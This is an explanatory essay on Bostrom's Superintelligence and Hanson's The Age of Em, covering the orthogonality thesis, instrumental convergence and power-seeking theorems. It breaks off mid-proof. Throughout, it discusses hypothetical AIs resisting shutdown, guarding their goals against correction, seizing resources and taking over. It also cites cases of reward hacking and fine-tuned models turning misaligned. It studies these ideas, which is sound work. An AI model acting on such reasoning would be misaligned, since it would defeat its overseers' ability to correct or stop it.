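# Bostrom's Superintelligence and Hanson's The Age of Em: their main claims and their critics

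## What are the two books about, and why are they read together?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) are about what would follow if machines could do the mental work that people do now. Bostrom, a philosopher, asks what a machine far more capable than any human would do, and whether its makers could keep control of it. Hanson, an economist, asks the narrower question of what society would be like if engineers could copy human brains into computers and put the copies to work.

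Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014, and it reached the United States that September (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). The 2016 paperback has a new afterword on recent developments in the field (Bostrom, 2016). Hanson's *The Age of Em* came out in hardback on 1 June 2016. The revised paperback, published on 5 June 2018, has four new sections, 18% more text and 42% more citations.

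The two men knew each other's work well. Bostrom founded and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, which ran from 2005 to 2024. Hanson was a research associate there while teaching economics at George Mason University. Bostrom thanks Hanson in his book and opens the first chapter with Hanson's estimates of how fast the world economy has grown. By those estimates, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years among farmers, and every 6.3 years under industry. Farming sped up growth roughly 250-fold, and industry sped it up again roughly 140-fold. Another jump of about that size would give an economy that doubles every two weeks.

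Bostrom reports this number but puts little weight on it, because he thinks there are better reasons to take machine intelligence seriously than extending a historical trend. Hanson does rely on the trend, which is one of his two grounds for expecting very fast growth. The other is the time that factories need to duplicate their own mass.

### The basic terms

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it is good at only one thing. The definition does not specify how the intellect is built or whether it has conscious experience.

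A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom's stock example, which he repeats in a short interview, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), is a machine whose final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. The machine doesn't value its survival for its own sake, but there will be fewer paperclips if people turn it off, so staying on is an instrumental goal and the machine has a reason to stop them.

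Brain emulation means building a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Bostrom describes three stages. First, machines scan a preserved brain, probably in thin slices under electron microscopes. Software then turns the images into a three-dimensional map of the neurons and combines it with models of how each type of neuron works. Finally, a powerful computer runs the result. Hanson calls the product an "em". He told the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the process is like moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can study the program and write a new one that seems to do the same thing, or make the new computer imitate the old one and run the original program unchanged. The second method works even if nobody understands the program. Likewise, emulating a brain requires knowing how each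 kind of cell processes signals, but not how the cells together produce thought.

The last two terms, "singleton" and "multipolar outcome", describe who holds power. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one able to block any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. The term is neutral, since a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which many competing agents hold power and none dominates.

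### Bostrom's argument

Stripped of its many qualifications, the central argument of *Superintelligence* runs like this:

1. Several paths could lead to superintelligence, including AI software, brain emulation and the enhancement of human brains, so at least one of them will probably get there.
2. Once a machine reaches roughly human level, it may improve itself or its successors so quickly that superintelligence follows in a short time.
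3. A takeoff that fast could give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination.
4. A machine's intelligence does not settle its final goals, which could have nothing to do with human welfare.
5. Whatever its final goal, such a machine would probably find survival, resources and greater capability useful as means.
6. Unless its makers have solved the problem of controlling it beforehand, the default outcome is therefore an existential catastrophe: human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become.

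*The Superintelligent Will* (2012) had already set out Bostrom's two claims about goals as the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. The book adds the setting that makes them alarming, a machine that nobody can stop. The makers of a weak machine can fix a badly designed goal, but Bostrom argues that in an unstoppable machine the goal would be permanent, because the machine would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

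The links do not all depend on one another. If takeoff were slow, which Bostrom says he cannot exclude, rival projects would have time to catch up, and the case for one machine ruling the world would be much weaker. The two claims about goals would not be affected, but they would apply to many machines instead of one. Whether the result was still a catastrophe would depend on how those machines and the people around them restrained each other.

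### Hanson's argument

Hanson's chain starts from a technology and goes on to its social consequences:

1. Within roughly a century, cheap computers, detailed brain scans and good models of brain cells will make it possible to run brain emulations cheaply, before other kinds of AI reach human level.
2. An employer can train one em for a job and then copy it, skills included, as many times as there is work.
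3. With so many able workers competing, wages fall close to subsistence, which for an em is the cost of renting hardware and paying for energy and other services.
4. Because factories can now turn out workers as fast as they turn out machines, the economy doubles every few weeks.
5. Ems adapt to these conditions and form a new kind of society, in a few dense, hot cities, with long hours and with habits closer to those of farmers than to those of rich people today.

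Hanson's method depends on two assumptions. The first is that when ems appear, AI software written in other ways will be less than halfway to human abilities, which leaves a long period in which ems are the best workers available. The second is that brains are too complicated to redesign, so engineers can make limited tweaks to an em and run it faster or slower, but cannot usefully reorganise its mind. The second assumption gets less attention but matters just as much. What economists and sociologists know about humans applies to ems if they stay psychologically human, but might not if engineers could rebuild them freely.

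### What each author claims to know

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he is not arguing that a big breakthrough in AI is near, or that anyone can predict precisely when one might come, though he found it "somewhat likely" to happen this century. He also writes that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", but he thinks the competing views are worse, especially what he calls the null hypothesis, that people can safely ignore superintelligence for the time being.

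Bostrom reported combined surveys of experts on when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Bostrom thought these answers gave too little probability to later dates. He also thought it more likely than the experts did that superintelligence would soon follow human-level machines, and he expected the outcome to be either extremely good or extremely bad rather than something in between.

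So *Superintelligence* is an analysis of a risk, and its conclusion is conditional. When asked in the 2014 interview how long we have, Bostrom answered "Nobody knows." He now writes on his home page that the birth of superintelligence is "presumably not very far off". None of the six steps above depends on a date, so this change doesn't affect the argument, but it implies less time for the safety work that the argument calls for.

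Hanson, by contrast, assumes that emulations are cheap, repeatedly applies standard results from physics, economics and other social sciences to that assumption, and combines the answers into one consistent scenario. When he has to choose a detail, he picks the most likely value or a simple one that makes the analysis easier. He usually assumes, for example, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He told Horgan plainly that the scenario may not happen. He defended the book by arguing that if the future deserves a hundred books on different scenarios, any scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves one, and that the em scenario meets this standard.

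Elsewhere, in a summary of his opening chapter, Hanson goes further and calls the next era "likely" to come from brain emulations, sometime in the next century or so. That is a very different claim from a one percent chance, and a reader's judgment of the book depends on which one they hold him to. If some other form of AI arrives first, the "likely" claim would be a failed forecast, but under the one percent claim the book would still be sound reasoning about a world that did not come about.

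### One agent or many

The books differ mainly in how many agents matter. In Bostrom's central case, a single project pulls so far ahead that the future depends on one machine's final goal. In Hanson's, a huge population of ems competes for work, and this competition, rather than anyone's goal, decides the result by rewarding the ems and cities that produce the most at the lowest cost.

The books also describe different kinds of minds. Bostrom expects most AIs to be alien, with no love, hate or pride unless someone builds those in. Hanson's world may be harsh, but its ems are recognisably human. They inherit their desires from the people who were scanned, including desires that no longer serve any purpose.

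Each book also discusses the other's main scenario. Bostrom has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, with sections on wages, unemployment and population growth that cover much of Hanson's ground, and then asks whether a singleton might form later. Hanson, who had debated the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on this subject in 2008, has a section on the intelligence explosion near the end of his book. He expects the em economy to double many times before human-level AI software appears, and thinks it quite unlikely that such software would then undergo such an explosion in one small place and take over the world. This overlap makes the books useful to read together. Both begin with minds that can run on computers, but they disagree about whether an early leader would keep its lead.

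### Early reception

Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* for an earlier version of himself, and warned that this might be a small audience. But it became a *New York Times* best-seller, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called it "a curious nonfiction book". Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. Musk also gave $10 million for AI safety research, of which $1.5 million was to go toward a centre led by Bostrom.

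In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Brundage (2015) says that much of the press coverage got Bostrom's argument wrong. Opinion writers tried to debunk Bostrom and his admirers by listing things that the AI of the day could not do. But Bostrom's claim was that making superintelligent AI safe is hard enough to justify starting decades ahead, and he never said the danger was close. Brundage also found that people often misunderstood the claims about goals. He explains that an agent could, without contradiction, be as intelligent as Einstein and have the final goal of counting blades of grass. People also commonly pictured an army of evil robots, but Bostrom said in the 2014 interview that his concern has nothing in particular to do with robotics, and that most dangerous goals are not evil in themselves.

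Brundage's review praises Bostrom highly, saying he demolished any reasonable case for ignoring the subject. It does not say he proved a rapid takeover likely, and it reports doubts from three people. Hanson saw no way for one project to outpace the rest of the world, because he considered intelligence a collection of many mental skills with "no one place to improve it". The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding strongly speeds up a technology's progress, which matters because Bostrom expects a burst of progress once AI systems add their own effort to the research. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might stall research, leaving computers about as smart as people but with faster access to knowledge.

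Brundage was least satisfied with Bostrom's advice. Bostrom proposes that society slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which is hard to disagree with, but he gives little help in telling them apart. For example, he considers whether to promote brain emulation but does not reach a firm answer.

*The Age of Em* drew admiring reviews, Horgan noted, even from people who found its extrapolations improbable. The *Wall Street Journal* called it "not put-downable", and the *Guardian* likened its vision to Hieronymus Bosch. Hanson, who had written about uploaded minds as early as a 1994 essay, complained to Horgan that people had argued for decades about whether ems were possible and whether they would be conscious, but almost nobody else had tried to work out carefully what they would do to society.

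## Can a highly intelligent machine have any goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. If this is right, we can't count on kindness and good judgment to grow with a machine's intelligence, as people often expect. Superintelligence would be little cause for worry if they did, since a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would also see why it shouldn't.

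The orthogonality thesis takes its name from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that almost every point on it represents a possible agent. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition covers how well an agent achieves its goals, but not whether they are worth achieving. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, compares it to how economists talk about rationality. Many philosophers would call someone whose goal is to count blades of grass irrational, but an economist would not, as long as that person's choices were consistent.

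Bostrom argues that human minds are all very similar compared with the range of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains are nearly identical. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, because it would have evolved, but a machine need not care about any of these. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

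Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also counts as an agent's goal only if it connects with the way the agent makes decisions, and this takes some processing power. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The 2012 paper called these constraints "weak", but Bostrom dropped the word from the book. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post that compares the two versions, objects that the exceptions rule out huge numbers of combinations and so, strictly speaking, defeat the thesis. The objection is fair if "any" is read literally. But the exceptions still allow a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, because the limits on memory and processing affect only minds of low intelligence, and the last exception affects only goals that attack intelligence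 itself.

### Possible, likely, or what training produces

In casual discussion, people use "orthogonality" for three different claims: that a superintelligence with a bizarre or harmful goal is possible, that such a machine is likely, and that today's training methods produce such machines. Evidence for one claim may not support the others.

Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. In a footnote he explains that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal or one that respects humans. He addresses likelihood in one sentence elsewhere in the same paper, where he remarks that an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

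In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of the thesis, Bostrom's colleague Armstrong (2013) goes further, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist as real machines, not only as mathematical idealisations. He claims only that such machines are possible. In one argument, he imagines someone who has a strange goal and is able to build a superintelligence. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that this person could not build one that shares the goal, and it is hard to see what would stop them.

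*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that readers slip from the modest claim to a much bolder one. In one of the author's polls, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the author admits that the wording may have misled people. The logical point doesn't depend on the polls. Nearly every combination of intelligence and goal could be possible, and nearly every machine that anyone builds could still have decent goals, because most developers want that and it turns out not to be very hard. Bostrom allows that a brain emulation might inherit the motives of the person scanned.

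The claim that a highly intelligent machine can have any goal counters the view that a superintelligence would automatically be good, but it does not show that catastrophe is the default outcome. To show that, Bostrom also needs reasons to expect bad goals in practice and his argument that many different goals would lead a machine to seek power.

### Can a belief supply a goal?

Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, sets out the simplest objection step by step. Slightly condensed, it runs:

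1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs are, including its moral beliefs.
2. An agent with accurate moral beliefs is motivated to act on them.
3. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some goals.
4. So the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to have the forbidden goals.

Bostrom's quickest answer comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. For example, someone who believes there is water over the hill won't go to get it unless they want water. On this view, a machine could believe every truth about morality and still not care, so step 2 fails.

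Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, and Bostrom doesn't want his thesis to depend on it. He describes three ways the thesis could hold even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own. First, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce. Second, a mind might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Third, engineers might build a system so alien that it has nothing resembling beliefs and desires.

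Danaher finds the appeal to overriding desires unconvincing. He argues that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they should motivate very strongly, since a moral belief gives a decisive reason to act. But people often do what they sincerely believe to be wrong, which counts against his argument. A participant in *Superintelligence 9*, an online reading group on the book, objected instead that if other desires can always outweigh motivating beliefs, then Hume was close enough to right that the difference hardly matters. That seems correct, so the appeal to overriding desires adds less independent support than it appears to.

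The suggestion that intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs is more promising. In 2012 Danaher thought that skill in means-ends reasoning must include skill in forming accurate beliefs, but two years later he found the suggestion harder to refute. He compared it with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection rewards survival and need not produce minds that reliably form true beliefs. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips needs accurate beliefs about steel and about what people will do to stop it, but it may have no use for accurate beliefs about what it ought to do. It could still form them as a by-product of being good at finding things out.

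Danaher points out that, for the system with no beliefs or desires, Bostrom says only that the thesis would hold if someone could build such a system to pursue any given goal. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. Danaher ends the 2014 post by saying that we should probably act "as if" the thesis is true, because the philosophy is uncertain and the stakes are high. He would give this cautious advice even if he thought the thesis had a fair chance of being false.

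### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Another objection to the thesis is that some goals are irrational, so a sufficiently intelligent agent could not keep them. Bostrom takes his example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares in the normal way about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. On Monday he will accept agony on Tuesday to avoid a slight ache on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would.

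Parfit thinks this indifference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that. Even if the man is irrational in some deep sense, he could be excellent at predicting and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. Danaher calls this "a dubious definitional game". He thinks the man's attitude seems irrational because someone with great skill at planning could not sustain it.

Danaher may be right about this man. His preferences on Monday conflict with those he will have on Tuesday, and a good planner would notice. But Bostrom doesn't need an example this hard to defend. A paperclip maximiser has the same goal on Monday as on Tuesday, and no part of that goal conflicts with another. Even if skilled planning rules out goals that conflict with themselves, many consistent and terrible goals remain.

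Bostrom also has a good reason to use the narrow definition. He wants to know what powerful systems would do, and a machine could greatly influence the world even if it fell short of a philosopher's standard of full rationality.

Bostrom handles moral facts in the same way. He says the thesis could still be true even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully understands them is moved to obey them, because a machine might be faultless at means-ends reasoning but lack whatever faculty is needed to understand moral facts fully. This is consistent, but it fits awkwardly with his broad definition of a superintelligence, since ethics is presumably one of the domains in which it must excel.

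### One word, two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument for existential risk to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise is true only on a suitable reading of "intelligence". The first needs general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The second needs instrumental intelligence, the ability to serve a given goal without questioning it. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

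Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, the premise about goals looks doubtful, because humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superior mind should be able to as well. If it means instrumental intelligence, the premise about control looks doubtful. A program that excels at Go has no knowledge of anything outside the board, so it threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as electricity, people and its own survival. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can think like the general would stop short of questioning its goal.

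Their example is an imaginary, enormously powerful Go program. In the usual stories, it can work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But apparently it can't conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

The best reply is that the machine could consider changing its goal and still keep it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser that is considering whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and since it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. Switching would almost always mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. All its reasoning, including its reflection on goals, serves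 the goal it already has. Häggström concludes that the risk argument requires only instrumental intelligence. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, similarly argues that a superintelligence could be the best in the world at writing ethics papers and have no wish to act on them.

Häggström describes one exception. A stronger AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, and offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser agrees because doing so means more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases like this, which depend on the AI's environment, to separate two versions of the thesis. The strong version is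 that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal can exist in any environment, and the weak version is that nearly every pairing can exist in at least one. The paper's examples refute only the strong version.

Müller and Cannon can answer that humans revise their deepest goals. Dung replies that people never revise their basic drives to breathe and eat, and that machines may differ from us anyway. Häggström thinks humans change their aims so easily because they don't clearly know what they want. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view as humans do. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had always been to make paperclips until something worthier came along, not to maximise them.

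Häggström later concedes that this answer is partly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal of that kind. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore retains some force. The replies show why a machine with a definite final goal would keep that goal, but not that a very intelligent machine must have one. It might be as muddled about its aims as people are. Such a machine wouldn't necessarily be kind, though, and Müller and Cannon accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could itself do very great damage.

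### Would moral truth be enough?

Häggström's reply also takes "better" to mean better by the standard of the agent's own goal. A moral realist, who thinks that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone wants, will reject that. If moral truths resemble mathematical ones, a superintelligence could discover them and see that its goal was bad.

But realism alone is not enough to make the machine good. Häggström explains that sufficiently intelligent agents must also be able to discover the moral truth, and that knowing it must compel them to act accordingly. He calls these two conditions, together with realism, the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The view that moral judgment brings motivation with it is called internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism. About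 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% towards its opposite. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the combination must be less popular than the separate figures suggest.

Dung replies that even the strongest internalism would not protect anyone. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice but feel no pull to follow it. An internalist can accept that such a person exists and say only that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgments. The internalist can say the same of a machine that states that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but describing the machine this way has no effect on what it does.

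*Against Coercion* (2026) has the same problem. It argues that if moral realism is true, a future AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. This conclusion applies only to genuine moral agents. Dung's machine would not be one, and the argument does not rule out building it.

Dung discusses a more empirical version of the worry from the philosopher Peter Railton, who points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence that moral learning and general learning depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove a machine's sensitivity to ethical considerations without damaging its intelligence. In a short summary of his paper, Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Dung replies that moral understanding still doesn't entail moral motivation.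 This reply protects the claim that intelligence without moral concern is possible, but Railton's point is about what is likely. If he is right, moral concern could usually come with intelligence even though nothing guarantees it. However, all the evidence is from humans, who share one evolutionary history.

A machine that did what is morally right might also harm us. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers the possibility that the correct morality tells us only to maximise pleasure. A machine that obeyed it would convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. As a compromise, he suggests using almost the whole accessible universe for this purpose and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves.

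Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability. That possibility reduces the risk from superintelligence without eliminating it, and he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10%. He also credits Armstrong with pointing out a middle position, that the goals of self-revising machines may settle at one of a limited number of stable points, rather than at almost any point or at a single moral truth. Designers would then have to find out which stable points are good and start the machine close to a good one.

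### Do knowledge and values come apart in practice?

Heylighen (2026) argues against the thesis in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, drawing on biology and computer science. He says that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both served survival. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is judging it bad and also, in effect, predicting that it is poisonous. He argues that values filter out what is irrelevant, and that no mind could manage without them. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have to consider some 4 × 10^88 sequences to check them all, and the real world is far more open than a chessboard. Heylighen concludes that a machine that judged every option only by its effect on the number of paperclips would never finish its calculations.

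Heylighen thinks that language models avoid this problem because they learn from human writing what is plausible in a given context, and learn human values along with it. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will not suggest feeding people into the factory, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

Heylighen is surely right that intelligence needs ways to ignore most possibilities, but his own example of chess shows that a filter for relevance need not contain any human morality. Computers play chess far better than any human without examining 10^88 sequences, because they have learned which positions are promising, and their only goal is the trivial one of winning. Heylighen can fairly answer that success in a closed game proves little about the open world, but his argument is then about which machines are practical. He accepts that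 a misguided company might try to build a single-minded maximiser, though he thinks it astronomically unlikely that the machine would get far.

Dung instead takes current methods as evidence that goals and ability can be separate. In standard reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and the system learns to get as much of it as possible. Developers can make a system excellent at pursuing almost any reward, including pointless ones, and some game-playing systems have gone round in circles indefinitely because that earned points. If the reward fixes the goal, then goals and ability are separate in these systems. Dung leaves open whether this extends to a machine with broad abilities in the real world, since learning to handle many complex tasks might work only with certain rewards. He also notes that systems trained in other ways may not have final goals in the same sense.

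For language models, which learn from human text before any reinforcement learning, the evidence is mixed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that these models show a high degree of moral understanding and so are less prone to exploit badly worded instructions. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral scenarios and compared their judgments with those of a representative sample of Americans. Each developer's larger, more capable models were further from the human answers than its smaller ones. This counts against the view that models' values move closer to ours as they become more capable, though a moral realist could reply that the larger models' judgments were better than the average American's. The scenarios also test only a model's judgments, which may differ from its behaviour.

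Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small set of examples, gives a more direct test of whether values can change separately from capability. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned the model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried to give models better tendencies by changing the text they first learned from, but all four of its models still became broadly misaligned after similar fine-tuning. So the values a model absorbs from human writing are not firmly fixed, which is a problem for Heylighen's account. But orthogonality also requires the model to stay as capable as before, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the usual measure of misalignment doesn't distinguish it from a general loss of capability.

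## Would machines with different goals seek power and survival?

A strange goal doesn't by itself make a machine dangerous. A machine that only wants to calculate the digits of pi could sit on a desk and calculate forever, but Bostrom doesn't expect it to stay there, because of his second claim about goals, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. Most of the later criticism is about whether the second claim follows from the first.

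If the thesis is right, people can predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its final goals. The predictions should improve as the machine gets smarter, since a smarter agent is more likely to notice what would help it reach its goals.

The idea is older than Bostrom's paper. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves, keep their goals from being changed, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

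Bostrom credits Omohundro but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He notes that people have no drive to fill in their tax returns, though doing so keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with almost everything else they want. His claim is also weaker than Omohundro's, which covered advanced systems of any design. Bostrom writes about many agents in many situations and spends much of his paper on exceptions.

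### Five things that help with almost any goal

Self-preservation is the simplest of Bostrom's five categories. The paperclip maximiser's reason to avoid being switched off applies to most agents whose goals extend into the future. But a program that can copy itself exactly may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal survives.

For this reason Bostrom thinks that keeping one's present final goals, which he calls goal-content integrity, is in a sense more basic than survival. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

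An agent may still have reasons to change its goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it in a deal. It might change goals to please or frustrate others who care which goals it has. It might want to become a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. It might also delete part of its goals to save memory, if that part is bulky and will almost never matter. Omohundro adds that a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products.

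In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler reject altogether the claim that machines would have reason to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has, because by then it no longer has the old one. They may be right about what counts as irrational, but their argument matters less for predicting what machines will do. A machine that chooses by forecasting results will judge a change of goal beforehand by its old goal, as Häggström's paperclip maximiser does, and will usually reject it.

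Cognitive enhancement, the next category, covers better reasoning and more information. Both help with most goals, but they take time, effort and memory, and an agent with a reliable expert to consult may need little knowledge of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. But he expects an agent with fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence to value more intelligence very highly, because it could determine who shapes the whole future.

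Technological perfection means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent wants. Whether a technology is an improvement depends on whose goals it serves. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good reasons, since the looms threatened to make their skills worthless. Even a singleton might leave some technologies undeveloped because it had no use for them or feared they would help rebels.

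The last category, resource acquisition, threatens people most directly, because their bodies and their planet contain matter a machine could use. Bostrom argues that, with advanced technology, even a machine without rivals would have little reason to stop acquiring resources, because one successful self-copying space probe could begin colonising much of the observable universe. A machine that cared only about its home planet could still use the extra matter to build defences, or computers to work out how best to run the planet.

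In a footnote, Bostrom extends this to an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check again and again that there really are 32, provided that doing so had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do. The exceptions are agents that lack easy ways to gather resources and latecomers whose rivals have already taken everything. He also concedes that a superintelligence unsure whether it has powerful rivals would face strategic questions that nobody fully understands.

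Most of these exceptions are cases where a thing would be useful but not worth the trouble. Bostrom deals with them case by case, which leaves open how often the trouble would be worth it. Sharadin finds a gap earlier in the argument, contending in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the accounts philosophers have offered don't support his conclusion about the danger from AI.

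### An agent with random goals

A small example shows how the formal arguments work. Suppose a machine can end up with one of four outcomes, A, B, C or D. Nobody knows which it prefers, so we treat all 24 possible rankings as equally likely. Accepting shutdown leads to A, while staying on lets the machine choose among B, C and D. Each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so the probability that it must stay on to get its favourite is 3/4. If staying on let it choose among 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 99%.

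The machine in this example doesn't value its life, and A isn't especially bad. Staying on is more likely to be the better choice only because it leaves the machine more options.

The machine might instead have two ways of staying on. It could cooperate with people and choose among B, C and D, or seize power and choose among E, F and G. Its favourite of the six is equally likely to be in either group, so counting the options gives no reason to expect a takeover. The argument would predict one only if seizing power opened up more options than cooperation. That may be true, but it is a claim about the world that counting can't establish.

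Both results depend on treating goals as random draws. The figure of 3/4 describes an observer's ignorance about the machine's goals. Suppose the makers have trained the machine to accept shutdown, and there is a 90% chance that the training worked and the machine prefers A to every other outcome. Then the chance that it would rather stay on is 10%, no matter how many outcomes it could reach by staying on.

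The odds also depend on what counts as one outcome. If the machine could choose among three ways of shutting down, and each counted separately, the odds would fall to even. Counting them separately seems silly because few goals would distinguish between them, but that objection relies on information about the machine's goals.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this sort of counting into a mathematical theory. They use the Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning with a finite set of states. The next state depends on the current state, the agent's action and sometimes chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues represent highly intelligent agents by optimal policies, which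 are rules for acting that collect as much discounted reward as possible.

They take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure the power of a state s as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, V is the most reward an agent with that function can collect starting from s, and E is the average over all draws. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control. The fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

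They also have to define "most" goals. Shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a set of versions of it. An action tends to be optimal if, for any reward function, it is optimal for at least as many of these versions as its rival. The proof pairs these versions up. Suppose that going right leads to a region containing a copy of everything on the left, plus something extra. For any version that makes left better, swapping the rewards on the left with those on the matching states on the right gives a version that makes right better. Going right is therefore optimal for at least as many versions as going left.

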